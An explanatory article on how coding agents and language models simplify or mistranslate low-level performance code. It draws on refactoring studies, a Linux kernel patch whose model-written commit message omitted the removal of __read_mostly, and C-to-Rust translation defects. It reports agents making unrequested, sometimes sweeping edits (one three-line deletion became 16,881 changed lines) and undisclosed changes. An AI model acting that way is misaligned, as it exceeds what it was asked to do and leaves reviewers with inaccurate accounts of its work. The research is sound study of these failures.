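# How coding agents simplify away low-level performance code, and how to protect it

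## Why fast code can look like a mistake

A performance idiom is a coding technique that takes an unusual form to suit the processor, the memory or the compiler. Programmers use these idioms in operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, databases and video codecs, usually in the hot path, the small part of a program that accounts for most of its running time. The code often looks odd. It may use arithmetic where a reader expects an `if`, let a counter overflow on purpose, or pad a data structure with bytes that nothing ever reads. The term "idiomatic code" means nearly the opposite, code written the way readers of the language expect.

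Programmers routinely refactor odd code into a more familiar form, changing how it reads without intending to change what it does. Coding agents, AI systems that read, edit and run code in a repository with little step-by-step direction, now do this too. When an agent tidies a performance idiom, the program may be just as fast, faster, slower or broken, and ordinary tests often don't reveal which. There are few documented cases of an agent doing such damage. More evidence comes from models that translate code between languages, from compilers, and from human programmers who made the same mistakes earlier.

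### What the compiler may change

A processor executes machine code, a sequence of small instructions such as load, add, compare and jump. A compiler produces that sequence from source code in a language like C or Rust. An optimising compiler may delete, merge and reorder operations rather than translate the source line by line. It may also replace a multiplication with a shift, or unroll a loop, which means repeating the loop's body several times per pass to reduce overhead or expose work that can run in parallel. The C standard requires these changes to preserve the program's observable behaviour, which is essentially its input and output plus volatile accesses (reads and writes that the compiler must perform as written, for instance because the address belongs to a device). Observable behaviour doesn't include running time, so a compiler that made every program ten times slower could still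 conform to the standard.

Two programs can print the same numbers but take very different amounts of time. One reason is that some instructions take longer than others. On a current desktop processor, an addition takes about one clock cycle, an integer division takes several to a few dozen, and a read from main memory takes a couple of hundred. Another reason is that the processor can work on many instructions at once when none of them needs another's result. A rewrite that makes each calculation depend on the one before it, when they used to be independent, can therefore slow the program down without adding any instructions.

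Because the processor overlaps instructions, it has to start on the ones after a conditional jump before it knows the condition's value. It predicts the direction from how the jump went before. A correct prediction causes almost no delay, while a wrong one typically throws away ten to twenty cycles of work. Branch prediction works well on regular data but is wrong about half the time when either outcome is equally likely and the order is random. Branchless code avoids the prediction by computing the choice with arithmetic or with a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. In C, `sum += x & -(x >= 128)` adds `x` when it is at least 128 and adds zero otherwise, without a jump, but most readers would prefer an `if`.

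The processor moves data between main memory and its small, fast caches in blocks called cache lines, commonly 64 bytes long, so reading one byte also brings in its neighbours. Looping through an array in order therefore makes better use of each fetch than jumping between distant addresses, which wastes most of each line. When several processor cores write to different data in the same line, they contend for it and slow down. Programmers prevent this slowdown, called false sharing, by adding padding that keeps the data on separate lines.

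Integers in C and Rust normally have a fixed width. An unsigned 32-bit integer in C holds values from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and adding one to the largest gives zero. This wraparound would be a serious bug in a bank balance, but designers of hash functions, checksums and random-number generators rely on it. Fixed-width integers also suit bit hacks, which shift, mask or combine an integer's bits. For example, `x & (x - 1)` clears the lowest bit that is set to 1. Python's integers grow instead of wrapping, which matters because much of the research on how models edit code uses Python.

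Undefined behaviour is an operation for which the language standard sets no requirements, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Signed integer overflow in C is the usual example. If a programmer writes `if (x + 1 < x)` to catch overflow of a signed `x`, the compiler may delete the check, because the condition can be true only if the addition overflows. Unsigned overflow is defined to wrap around, so changing `unsigned` to `int` for readability can turn deliberate wraparound into undefined behaviour, and the program may keep working until the next compiler upgrade.

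### Four results of a rewrite

Some simplifications change nothing at all below the source code:

```c
y = x << 3;    /* before */
y = x * 8;     /* after  */
```

For an unsigned `x`, mainstream compilers with optimisation on emit the same instructions for both lines. The reader gains and the program loses nothing.

A rewrite can also make the code faster, typically because the idiom has outlived the hardware that justified it:

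```c
n = table[x & 255] + table[x >> 8];    /* before */
n = __builtin_popcount(x);             /* after  */
```

Both lines count the 1 bits in a 16-bit number. The old one looks up two precomputed answers in memory. The compiler can turn the new one into a single instruction if the processor supports it and the build settings allow it.

The next pair gives the same value every time, more slowly:

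```c
slot = hash & (size - 1);    /* before */
slot = hash % size;          /* after  */
```

The two give the same result whenever `size` is a power of two. The programmer made sure that it always is, but if the program sets `size` only at run time, the compiler has no proof of that and must emit a division.

And a rewrite can be wrong. Here `now` and `deadline` are unsigned 32-bit counts of milliseconds, which wrap around every 49.7 days:

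```c
if ((int32_t)(now - deadline) >= 0) expire();    /* before */
if (now >= deadline) expire();                   /* after  */
```

The clean version works for weeks, until the counter wraps around. Then some timers fire immediately and others hang until the counter comes round again. The clumsy version handles the wrap correctly.

You can't reliably tell from the source which rewrites are harmless. Rewriting `x >> 3` as `x / 8` closely resembles the harmless first pair, but it can change the result when `x` is signed and negative. Whether a rewrite slows the code depends on the compiler and its settings, the processor, and sometimes the data.

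### What a passing test leaves open

A functional test runs code on some inputs and compares the outputs with expected values. All four rewrites above would pass a typical functional test. The first three compute the same results as before, and the timer fails only if a test checks it near the wraparound. Measuring speed requires a separate test, such as a microbenchmark, which times one small piece of code repeatedly. To interpret the result, you also need to know whether the code is in the hot path, because doubling the time of a function that accounts for 1% of a run makes the whole run only 1% longer.

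Input-output tests can't detect the loss of some properties, no matter how many you run. For example, cryptographers write constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on secret data. A constant-time comparison of two password hashes reads every byte, even after finding a mismatch. The obvious simplification returns at the first mismatch and gives the same answer for every input, but it lets an attacker who can time it precisely learn how many leading bytes matched.

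Compilers and processors reorder memory accesses, which can break multithreaded code. A memory barrier is an instruction or compiler directive that limits this reordering. It computes nothing, so it looks unnecessary. Because x86 processors reorder less than Arm processors, code without its barrier may pass every test on an Intel laptop and then corrupt data on an Arm server once in several million runs.

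Ordinary test suites miss many errors even when only outputs matter. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six language models simplify or speed up 364 Python functions and programs. They ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs, a method called differential testing. Of the 3,538 rewrites that ran, 19% to 35%, depending on the model, gave a different output at least once. The datasets' own tests missed about a fifth of these. The failure rate was about 26% for both simplification and optimisation, although the prompts told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. These rates are a poor guide to current agents, because the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and answered a single prompt, whereas an agent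 could have run tests and tried again. The share of failures that the tests missed is probably a better guide, since it depends on the tests as much as on the models. Differential testing also compares only outputs, so it would have passed the slow `%`.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) took human developers' patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python repair tasks, reverted the blocks of changed code one at a time, and reran the tests. The tests still passed for 33% of the blocks. Under a stricter check that also compared behaviour on extra inputs, only 3% of the blocks appeared unneeded. An agent that deletes code whenever the tests still pass would have been wrong to delete most of that 33%.

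### Why coding agents make such edits

Coding agents routinely clean up code. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits (recorded sets of changes) that agents had contributed to open-source Java projects, nine in ten of them from OpenAI's Codex. In 26.1% of the commits, the agent refactored code and the commit message said so. The stated purpose was maintainability in 52.5% of these and readability in 28.1%. These figures don't show who wanted the cleanup.

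Developers can also install the request as an add-on. Anthropic's *Code Simplifier*, made for its coding agent Claude Code, has 346,763 installs. It reduces nesting, removes redundant code and replaces nested conditional expressions with plainer structures, and it works "proactively" on recently modified code. Sawers, in *Anthropic open-sources its internal code-simplifier agent*, reports that the Claude Code team had used it internally and that it is meant for the end of a long session or before a complex merge. The first principle in Remote OpenClaw's *Code Simplifier*, an adapted version of the prompt, is "Never change what the code does - only how it does it." The next line requires the code's "features, outputs, and behaviors" to remain intact.

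This is very nearly the C standard's idea of observable behaviour, and it also leaves out speed. A function that returns the right answer in twice the time has kept its features and outputs, and whether it has kept its "behaviors" depends on how the agent interprets the word. A performance idiom consists entirely of *how* the code does something, which the prompt allows the agent to change. The prompt also asks for the removal of unnecessary comments that describe obvious code. That is sensible as long as the agent can tell an obvious comment from the only record of why a line looks strange.

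Other simplifiers have different limits on what they may change. The prompt of zerostack, a small coding agent written in Rust, has almost the same core principle but lists performance characteristics among the things to leave alone. Claude Code's built-in `/simplify` command runs four review agents in parallel, including one for efficiency, and applies their fixes. Anthropic notes that the review does not look for correctness bugs. Nous Research has a similar four-reviewer prompt for its Hermes agent. That prompt is meant for "code that already works" and leaves bug-hunting to a separate review. Simplification can also run automatically. According to Anthropic, if a user or project has its own skill (a stored set of instructions) named "simplify", recent versions of Claude Code direct the agent to run it before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests.

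Agents can also refactor code when nobody asked them to. The main study of this is *Refactoring Runaway*, by Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They took 128 bug reports and feature requests from Java projects and checked by hand that none was primarily a request for refactoring. Three agent frameworks, each running twelve language models, had produced 4,608 patches for these issues, of which 3,691 were usable. The researchers then searched every patch with RefactoringMiner, which detects more than a hundred kinds of refactoring.

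It found at least one refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches. The human developers who had resolved the same issues refactored more, in 36.72% of their patches, and averaged 1.75 refactorings per patch compared with the agents' 0.66. The agents' rate ranged from 14.68% to 25.85% across frameworks and from 11.46% (Doubao-1.5-pro) to 28.78% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) across models. In about one patch in ten, the agent refactored but the human developer had not. The agents' patches contained 73 kinds of refactoring and the human patches 46, but this comparison is not very informative because there were nearly thirty times as many agent patches.

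Patches with unrequested refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after statistical controls, but their odds of resolving the issue were not significantly different. When Tian and colleagues had two language models judge each refactoring, one called 46% of them unnecessary and the other 58%. The most common edit was to give part of an expression its own variable name, which in optimised C would usually compile to the same machine code. The average edit is therefore mild, but some are extreme. Outside the benchmark, one agent was asked to delete three lines of dead code and produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files. The study covers Java and models from 2024 and early 2025. It measured how often unrequested refactoring occurs, but not how often it affects performance idioms or whether it changes speed.

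Unannounced refactoring is common in ordinary projects too. Of the 51,412 refactorings that Horikawa and colleagues detected, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't indicate any refactoring. That is probably an underestimate, because they counted even general words like "add" and "fix" as signs of refactoring.

Part of the explanation may be that models treat a bug as a sign that the code around it is unreliable. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small faults in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. For one fault that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them validation and conversion that no test required. Faults in slice bounds and list indexing led to some of the largest excess edits. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token slip there looks like evidence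 of missing safety checks. If they are right, low-level hot paths are at particular risk, because they are full of terse index arithmetic. A request to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 0 matches the minimal repair.

Newer models still write code that the tests do not need, in about the same proportion as human developers. Across 18 recent models and 6,728 successful patches on SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues found that the tests did not need an average of 11% of the agents' code blocks. Human developers left slightly more by the same measure and slightly less under a stricter check. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers examined further, 89% changed the program's behavior on inputs close to the tested ones, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. Hardly any were leftover debugging code,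 and the agents had written 83% as part of the fix itself. When the researchers asked the models to justify every part of their own patches and remove what they could not justify, the models found about a third of the unneeded code.

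## A cache-layout hint lost from the Linux kernel

In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the stable releases of the Linux kernel, told a conference audience that a language model had written one of his patches, including the commit message. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch, and it had already been accepted for version 6.15. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reported the talk on the Linux news site LWN. Levin called the code correct and efficient, and presented the patch as the kind of small, well-defined job that models do well. The same day, a reader of the article noticed that the patch had removed the performance marker `__read_mostly`, and that the commit message didn't mention the removal.

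Corbet does not name the language model or describe how Levin ran it, so the model may or may not have been working as a coding agent when it edited the existing C code.

### What the patch changed

The patch belongs to the kernel's tracing system, which records events such as function calls while the kernel runs. To print an event, the kernel looks up the event's type number in a hash table called `event_hash` to find the functions that format that type. The table is an array of short lists, called buckets, and the kernel uses the type number to calculate which bucket to search.

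The tracing code had its own hand-written table. The patch, Levin (2025), in *tracing*, moved it to the kernel's standard hash-table interface, and the commit message gives simplicity and easier maintenance as the reasons. It added seven lines and deleted twelve. These are the ones that set the table's size and declare it:

```c
#define EVENT_HASHSIZE 128                                           /* before */
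#define EVENT_HASH_BITS 7                                            /* after  */

static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;   /* before */
static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);                /* after  */
```

The model got the size right. The old code specified the number of buckets, with a comment warning that it must be a power of two. The new interface takes a number of bits, and 2 to the power of 7 is 128. This is a small improvement because the interface computes the size as `1 << bits`, which is always a power of two, so the code no longer relies on someone reading the comment.

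The lookup changed as well:

```c
key = type & (EVENT_HASHSIZE - 1);                       /* before */
hlist_for_each_entry(event, &event_hash[key], node)      /* before */

hash_for_each_possible(event_hash, event, node, type)    /* after  */
```

Levin also said the model was right to drop the mask, the `&` operation that kept the lowest seven bits of the event's number. The tracing code no longer needs it because the interface's lookup macro hashes the number, which typically takes a multiplication and a shift and may be a few clock cycles slower than the mask. The interface comes from a header file that Levin wrote in 2012, *Statically sized hash table implementation*. Events now go into different buckets, but the loop still compares the full number, so it finds the same event.

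Deleting an entry also differs slightly. The old call, `hlist_del`, overwrites the deleted entry's pointers with invalid addresses, so code that wrongly uses the entry later will probably crash and reveal the bug. The new call, `hash_del`, resets the entry instead. Neither this change nor the new hash calculation appears in the commit message, and neither is likely to matter here.

The declaration is where the marker disappeared. It couldn't have stayed at the end of the line, because `DEFINE_HASHTABLE` expands to a declaration that ends with an initialiser, and the compiler rejects an attribute after that. But the same header has a second macro, identical except that it includes the marker:

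```c
static DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

With this line, the patch would have made the same simplification and kept the hint.

### What `__read_mostly` does

The marker affects only where a variable sits in memory. The compiler labels the variable with a section of the program, and the linker, which joins the compiled pieces, puts everything with that label in one place. Variables that rarely change then sit next to each other, away from those that processors keep updating. Some processor architectures don't support the marker and ignore it, according to an older comment in the kernel source that Chamberlain (2020) replaced with fuller guidance.

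The hint is meant to avoid false sharing. Each processor core keeps its own copies of the cache lines it has used recently. Any number of cores can hold the same line as long as they only read it, but before a core can write to the line, the hardware must invalidate all the other copies. The next core to read anything in that line has to fetch it again, even if the byte it reads hasn't changed, because the hardware tracks whole lines rather than individual variables.

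*False Sharing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example of a structure with a reference count and a 16-byte name in the same cache line. One core updates the count frequently. The name never changes after the kernel creates the object, but every core that reads it has to keep reloading the line.

Programmers can prevent this inside a structure with padding, alignment or a different order of fields. Suppose that every core reads `limit` and one core keeps changing `used`:

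```c
struct pool { long limit; long used; };                              /* shared   */
struct pool { long limit; long used __attribute__((aligned(64))); }; /* separate */
```

On a 64-bit Linux machine, each field takes eight bytes. In the first version, the fields are adjacent and usually share a cache line. In the second, the compiler starts `used` on a 64-byte boundary and rounds the structure's size up to 128 bytes, so `used` has a line to itself. Inserting 56 bytes of padding between the fields would also separate them, but without alignment, whatever follows the structure in memory could still share a line with `used`. The structure grows from 16 bytes to 128, and the extra 112 bytes will look wasted to a reader who doesn't know the reason for them.

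Reordering fields often uses no extra memory. The kernel documentation recommends grouping fields that are mostly read, grouping fields written at the same time, and keeping frequently read and frequently written fields on different cache lines. An agent could undo this order without deleting anything, by sorting the fields alphabetically or by topic. A compile-time assertion about the fields' positions can make the build fail when this happens.

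Another remedy in the documentation looks even more like a mistake:

```c
if (!test_bit(FLAG, &word)) set_bit(FLAG, &word);    /* before */
set_bit(FLAG, &word);                                /* after  */
```

The first line is the recommended form, particularly in loops. It tests the bit before setting it because a write invalidates other cores' copies of the cache line even when the value stays the same, whereas a read lets every core keep its copy. The second line drops the test, which is the obvious simplification because setting a bit that is already set doesn't change the result.

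False sharing can slow memory access considerably. The documentation mentions a slowdown after a change in the cache-line layout of `mmap_lock`, a lock that protects a process's memory map, but gives no figure for it. It does include a profile of a different case, the `tlb_flush1` test from the will-it-scale benchmark suite. Of 623,219 loads in the profile, 92,117, or about 15%, needed a line that another core had just modified. In one such line, 64 processors were reading two fields eight bytes apart. A contended load there took 170 to 234 clock cycles on average, depending on the function, which is roughly as long as a load from main memory. A load from a core's own nearest cache takes about five cycles.

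The profile has no "after" measurement, so it doesn't show how much a better layout would speed up the test. Some of the contention may also come from cores that really need the same data. The documentation warns that fixing even severe false sharing may bring no obvious speedup, because the bottleneck moves elsewhere, and that using extra memory for rarely used data often isn't worthwhile.

### Whether the loss did any harm

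On a 64-bit machine, each of the 128 buckets in `event_hash` is an eight-byte pointer, so the table takes up 1,024 bytes. If it starts on a cache-line boundary, it fills exactly 16 lines and shares none of them. If it starts partway through a line, it touches 17 lines, and other variables can share only the first and the last. Those two lines hold eight buckets between them, so the other 120 are safe from false sharing with other variables even without the marker.

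In the comments on Corbet's article, adobriyan, the reader who had spotted the loss, treated it as a bug. He wrote the correction as though prompting a model, telling Levin to use the other macro to restore the table's placement and to send the fix to the tracing maintainers.

Another commenter, comex, agreed that the marker was removed by mistake, because the commit message would have mentioned a deliberate removal. But he pointed out that only the two ends of the table could share a cache line with other data, and suggested that losing the marker might even be an improvement. Chamberlain advises using the marker only for data that hot paths use frequently, and packing that data tightly so that a hot path needs fewer cache lines. A large table with many empty buckets takes up space among the variables that benefit most from tight packing. Any gain from removing it would also be tiny, because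 a table in the middle of the section pushes its neighbours apart only at the point where it sits.

Steven Rostedt, who maintains the tracing code and had accepted the patch, commented as nevets (2025), in *ReviewGPT*. He also first thought this was a bug, because the kernel changes the table only at boot and when it loads or unloads a module. He later thought the marker could probably be removed, since the kernel uses the table only for trace output, where speed isn't critical, but he wanted that decision made in a separate patch. adobriyan likewise called the marker and the change of interface separate issues.

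A developer who removes the marker in a separate patch has to give a reason, and others can measure the effect or reverse the change without touching anything else. Here, someone who traced a slowdown to the commit would find a message about maintainability, with no indication that the table had moved in memory.

comex and Rostedt are probably right that the loss did no harm, although neither reported a measurement. That was a matter of luck, however. Nothing in the patch suggests that the model considered how often the kernel reads the table or what sits beside it, and the same edit could remove the marker from a small variable in a hot path. Even for hash tables, kernel developers sometimes want it. Eric Dumazet, a network developer at Google, changed Levin's header as part of moving a networking hash table into the read-mostly section, because the table rarely changed and the move "avoids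 potential false sharing."

Nobody had restored the marker to `event_hash` by January 2026, seven months after the discussion. A copy of Rostedt's *trace_output.c* (2008) from that month still defined the table with the plain `DEFINE_HASHTABLE`.

### How two experts missed it

Levin had written the interface and should have been well placed to notice the omission, but he had once made it himself. In *tracing output*, Levin (2012) proposed the same conversion in the last of 16 patches that moved parts of the kernel to his new hash table. He chose the name `EVENT_HASH_BITS` and the value 7. His declaration was identical to the one the model produced almost 13 years later, and it also dropped `__read_mostly` without comment. The omission was easier to excuse in 2012, because the macro that keeps the marker seems to have entered the header later, with Dumazet's change.

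The hand-written table was still there in 2025, so the kernel evidently never kept the 2012 patch. Nobody has established whether the model learned from that patch, which was posted to a public mailing list, or just made the most obvious conversion. Either way, the patch weakens comex's suggestion that a human would have been less likely to make this mistake.

Rostedt explained that he missed the removal because he thought Levin had written the patch and would not have "lightly removed" the marker without saying so. Trusting a colleague this way is sensible, since no maintainer can reconsider every word of every patch, but it depends on the commit message recording what the author knew he was changing. Here the model had written both the code and the message, so the message was not an independent check on the code. Rostedt also trusted Levin a little too much, given the 2012 patch, which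 Levin had sent to him among many others.

The loss was harder to see because `__read_mostly` appears only once in the patch, at the end of a line that any conversion to the new interface would have to replace. Rostedt called the patch "mostly a clean up" when he asked Levin for a new version to resolve a conflict with other tracing work. Levin sent one the same day that also removed `__read_mostly`. Testing wouldn't have revealed the loss, because the kernel prints the same traces wherever the table sits in memory.

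Rostedt was misled by his belief that an experienced colleague had chosen each line of the patch. LWN commenter excors argued that model-written code is hard to review because reviewers have learned to look for human mistakes, while models make errors that people don't, such as writing a professional-looking patch that calls nonexistent functions. That may hold in general, but it doesn't explain this case, because a human had made exactly the same mistake.

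He thought the patch looked like the output of a script, perhaps from a new code-analysis tool, and he considered asking Levin about it. He later wrote that he should have. He said that if he had known a model wrote all of it, he would have trusted it less, looked more closely and, he believed, caught the missing marker. He wrote this after others had pointed out the problem, but it is plausible, because anyone comparing the two declarations word by word would see that `__read_mostly` was gone.

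At the end of Levin's talk, audience member Tim Bird asked whether people might trust a model's output too much and let errors through. Levin agreed that models can be wrong, and added that humans often are too. Neither seems to have known that the patch on the slides was an example of a model's error getting through.

### Disclosing that a model wrote a patch

Some readers mainly faulted Levin for not disclosing who or what wrote the patch. One commenter was baffled that he had seen no need to, and Rostedt learned it only from the article. Another commenter, drago01, argued that nobody discloses which editor they used or whether it completed their code, and that what matters is whether the patch is correct, which reviewers should decide. Rostedt's account answers this well, because he would have reviewed the patch differently had he known who or what wrote it.

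The kernel project spent much of the following year working out a rule. In July 2025, Gilbert (2025) proposed in *docs* that commit messages should disclose automatically generated code. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the project's infrastructure, objected that the kernel already accepted plenty of generated material, including automatically formatted code and unit tests, without disclosure. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* now treat some tools differently because reviewers' time is limited, and they can use it better if they know which parts of a contribution came from tools. The guidelines exempt trivial tweaks and menial tasks such as correcting spelling.

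Levin himself drafted the rules for AI coding assistants in December 2025, after that year's summit of kernel maintainers. His patch, *docs*, also added a notice to AI models in the kernel's documentation, requiring them to read the rules before contributing. Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead developer, merged the rules on 10 February 2026 for Linux 7.0, according to the file's *History log*.

The general instructions for submitting patches then began to require disclosure too. According to *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst*, anyone who used an advanced coding tool must add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message, and leaving it out may hold up the patch. Penev (2026) made this disclosure in *ftrace*, a patch sent in May 2026 to simplify how the kernel allocates and frees the buckets of another hash table in the tracing code. The patch deleted 16 lines and added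 three, and its message named the tool and model as "Codex:GPT-5.5." Maintainers could therefore see from the start that Penev had used a coding tool, which Rostedt had learned three months late about the earlier patch.

Developers were still arguing about the rule in July 2026. One proposal, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would have deleted the requirement from the instructions for submitting patches. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, wanted to keep the tag but shorten it to "Assisted-by: LLM," arguing that naming the model gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little or no useful information. The shorter tag would still have been enough warning for Rostedt, who wanted to know whether a model had written the `event_hash` patch and didn't particularly care which one.

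## Bit operations and integer wraparound in code translated from C to Rust

The `event_hash` patch moved a table in memory without changing the kernel's output. A mistake in a bit hack or in deliberate wraparound arithmetic usually does change the output, so a test with the right input can catch it. The most detailed evidence on how language models handle such code comes from translating C into Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Researchers have built dozens of systems to do this, and the US defence research agency DARPA has a programme for it.

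Translating code from C to Rust is harder than tidying it in place, because the translator must rewrite every line. C and Rust share most of their arithmetic operators, but the rules for them differ, so a line can look the same after translation and still give a different result.

### Eleven translators tested again

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveys 34 systems that use language models to translate C to Rust. Each system's reported success rate was based on its own check. The original C and the translated Rust were both available in runnable form for only eleven systems, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven.

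The differential test used inputs generated by scripts and compared every output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. It treated the original C as correct, even where the C had a bug. For integer arguments, the scripts used the ends of the range, powers of two and their neighbours, and some values in between, which are good for finding errors in bit operations.

A difference counted only if the C code had no undefined behaviour on that input. To check this, Hassnain ran the C code with sanitizers, compiler options that add run-time checks for invalid operations. The C code also had to give the same result at three optimisation levels, and with both signed and unsigned `char`. Differences on inputs that broke a documented precondition of the original didn't count.

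Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations, counting each faulty mechanism once no matter how many inputs triggered it. Of these, 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the check never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the defect. One system, VERT, used a model checker, which explores a program's possible states, and it passed 21 defective translations without reaching the line that compared the results. The true number of defects is probably above 160, because the new tests caught only between 20% and 91% of the bugs that Hassnain planted in the translations to measure them, depending on the system.

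Most of the defects are unrelated to bit operations. About half of the 57 defects in a system called ACTOR come from reading numbers, because Rust's standard parser rejects text such as `" 12"` that the C functions accept. A translation of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes. One of VERT's translations replaced the formula n(2n − 1) with a loop that computes n², which is correct only when n is 0 or 1.

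A few defects involve the size or the bits of an integer. Six VERT functions returned a 32-bit integer where the C returned a 64-bit one, and overflowed. One ACTOR defect involved right-shifting a negative number. The clearest examples come from FLOURINE, which *Towards Translating Real World Code with LLMs* (Eniser, Christakis and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Hassnain tested 286 files presented as successful translations in FLOURINE's archive and found defects in six.

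### Packing four bytes into one integer

One of the six files contains a function that packs four bytes into a 32-bit integer. The C is a single line:

```c
return o1 | (o2 << 8) | (o3 << 16) | (o4 << 24);
```

Each shift moves a byte to its own position, and `|` combines them. For the inputs 24, 211, 56 and 46, the calculation goes like this:

| Byte | Shift | Value after the shift |
|---|---|---|
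| 24 | none | 24 |
| 211 | 8 bits | 54,016 |
| 56 | 16 bits | 3,670,016 |
| 46 | 24 bits | 771,751,936 |
| **Combined** | | **775,475,992** |

The variables are only eight bits wide, so 211 shifted left by eight places wouldn't fit in one of them. The shift works because C implicitly converts any integer narrower than `int` to `int` before doing arithmetic, a rule called integer promotion, and an `int` has 32 bits on the machines in question.

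Rust has no integer promotion, so the programmer has to widen the byte explicitly. The model did widen it, but too late:

```rust
o2.wrapping_shl(8) as u32    /* as translated */
(o2 as u32) << 8             /* correct       */
```

In the translated line, `o2` is still an eight-bit integer when the shift happens. `wrapping_shl` divides the shift distance by the integer's width and shifts by the remainder. For an eight-bit integer, distances of 8, 16 and 24 all become zero, so every byte stays where it was. The Rust code then adds the four bytes together and returns 24 + 211 + 56 + 46 = 337.

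The model also replaced `|` with addition, which is harmless in itself. If the bytes had been in their proper positions, none would have overlapped, so addition would have given the same result as `|`.

The choice of `wrapping_shl` did more damage because it bypassed a compiler check. According to *Operator expressions* in the Rust language reference, shifting an integer by its full width or more counts as overflow. When such a shift uses the ordinary `<<` operator and a constant distance, the compiler normally refuses to build the program. The model probably chose the wrapping method to imitate C's permissive arithmetic, and this suppressed the error that would have revealed the mistake. The idiomatic Rust version, `u32::from_le_bytes([o1, o2, o3, o4])`, avoids the mistake because the programmer doesn't write any shifts.

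The C line has undefined behaviour when `o4` is 128 or more, because the last shift moves a bit into the sign position of an `int`. Mainstream compilers still produce the expected bits. Hassnain's rule excludes inputs that trigger undefined behaviour, but an `o4` of 46 is below 128, so that input counts.

### A reversed shift and a multiplication

Two more of the six files contain a faulty mask. This is the standard way to make a mask that keeps the lowest `len` bits:

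```c
(1 << len) - 1    /* C               */
(1 >> len) - 1    /* Rust equivalent */
```

If `len` is 5, the C code shifts 1 left five places to get 32 (100000 in binary), then subtracts one to get 31 (11111). Applying that mask to 182 (10110110) leaves 22 (10110). The Rust code wrongly shifts the 1 right, which leaves zero. Subtracting one then takes the unsigned integer below its minimum value of zero.

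FLOURINE's build checks for overflow, so there the program panics (stops with an error). Without the checks, the result would wrap around to an integer whose bits are all 1. That mask keeps every bit, so 182 would stay 182. The two versions give the same result only when `len` is zero.

The model reversed an operator. This error doesn't come from any difference between C and Rust, so the model could also make it while editing C.

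In another file, the C code multiplies unsigned integers and lets the result wrap. For example, 70,000 × 70,000 is 4,900,000,000, which is too large for 32 bits, so C subtracts 4,294,967,296 and returns 605,032,704. The Rust translation uses a multiplication that panics on overflow in FLOURINE's build. It should have used `wrapping_mul`, which always wraps.

Whether anyone notices this defect depends on the build settings. Hassnain re-ran 88 cases from the eleven systems in which the Rust had crashed or produced a wrong integer result, this time with the overflow-check setting reversed. The Rust still differed from the C in all but two, both of which were overflow panics in FLOURINE's files. The multiplication is presumably one of those two, because without the checks the Rust would wrap as the C does.

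FLOURINE's log lists all six files as rejected. Each was a model's first attempt, and the fuzzer, using generated inputs, had correctly marked it as not equivalent to the C. A later attempt passed, but the archive contains the first one. The same mix-up affects 20 of the 286 files. These examples are therefore good evidence of the mistakes that 2024 models made, but not of mistakes that the fuzzer missed.

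### What overflow means in C and in Rust

In C, unsigned integers wrap around and signed overflow is undefined, but integer promotion complicates this rule for narrow types. If a program multiplies two `uint16_t` variables that both hold 65,535, C first converts them to signed `int`. The product, 4,294,836,225, is about twice the largest 32-bit `int`, so the multiplication is undefined. An agent that narrows a variable from `uint32_t` to `uint16_t` because its values always fit can introduce undefined behaviour without editing the arithmetic.

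A compiler option can also change how C handles signed overflow. The Linux kernel uses `-fno-strict-overflow`, which makes signed integers wrap as unsigned ones do, as Corbet explains in *Better handling of integer wraparound in the kernel* (2024). Kernel code that relies on this may break when someone copies it into a project that doesn't use the option.

Rust's overflow rules are the same for signed and unsigned integers. By default, ordinary arithmetic panics on overflow in debug builds, which developers use while writing the program, and wraps in release builds, the optimised ones they ship. They can turn the overflow checks on or off in either kind of build. Wrapping in a release build is well defined, but it still counts as an error in Rust. An older page of the language reference, *Behavior not considered unsafe*, distinguishes arithmetic overflow, which is erroneous, from wrapping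 arithmetic, which is intentional.

A programmer who wants a particular result on overflow can ask for it by name:

```rust
a + b                  /* panics in debug, wraps in release */
a.wrapping_add(b)      /* always wraps                      */
a.saturating_add(b)    /* stops at the largest value        */
a.checked_add(b)       /* returns "no result" on overflow   */
```

*Myths and Legends about Integer Overflow in Rust* gives a practical reason for this design. If programmers have to mark intended wraparound explicitly, tools that search for accidental overflow raise fewer false alarms. Using `wrapping_add` adds no run-time overhead, because it compiles to the same instruction as an unchecked addition. An overflow check usually needs an extra conditional jump and can stop the compiler from processing several array elements at once.

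To translate an unsigned `a + b` from C, a model must work out whether the author expected it to wrap, which is often unclear from the code. The model can easily choose plain `+` even when the wraparound was deliberate. The translation will then pass every test in a release build but panic in a debug build when the addition overflows.

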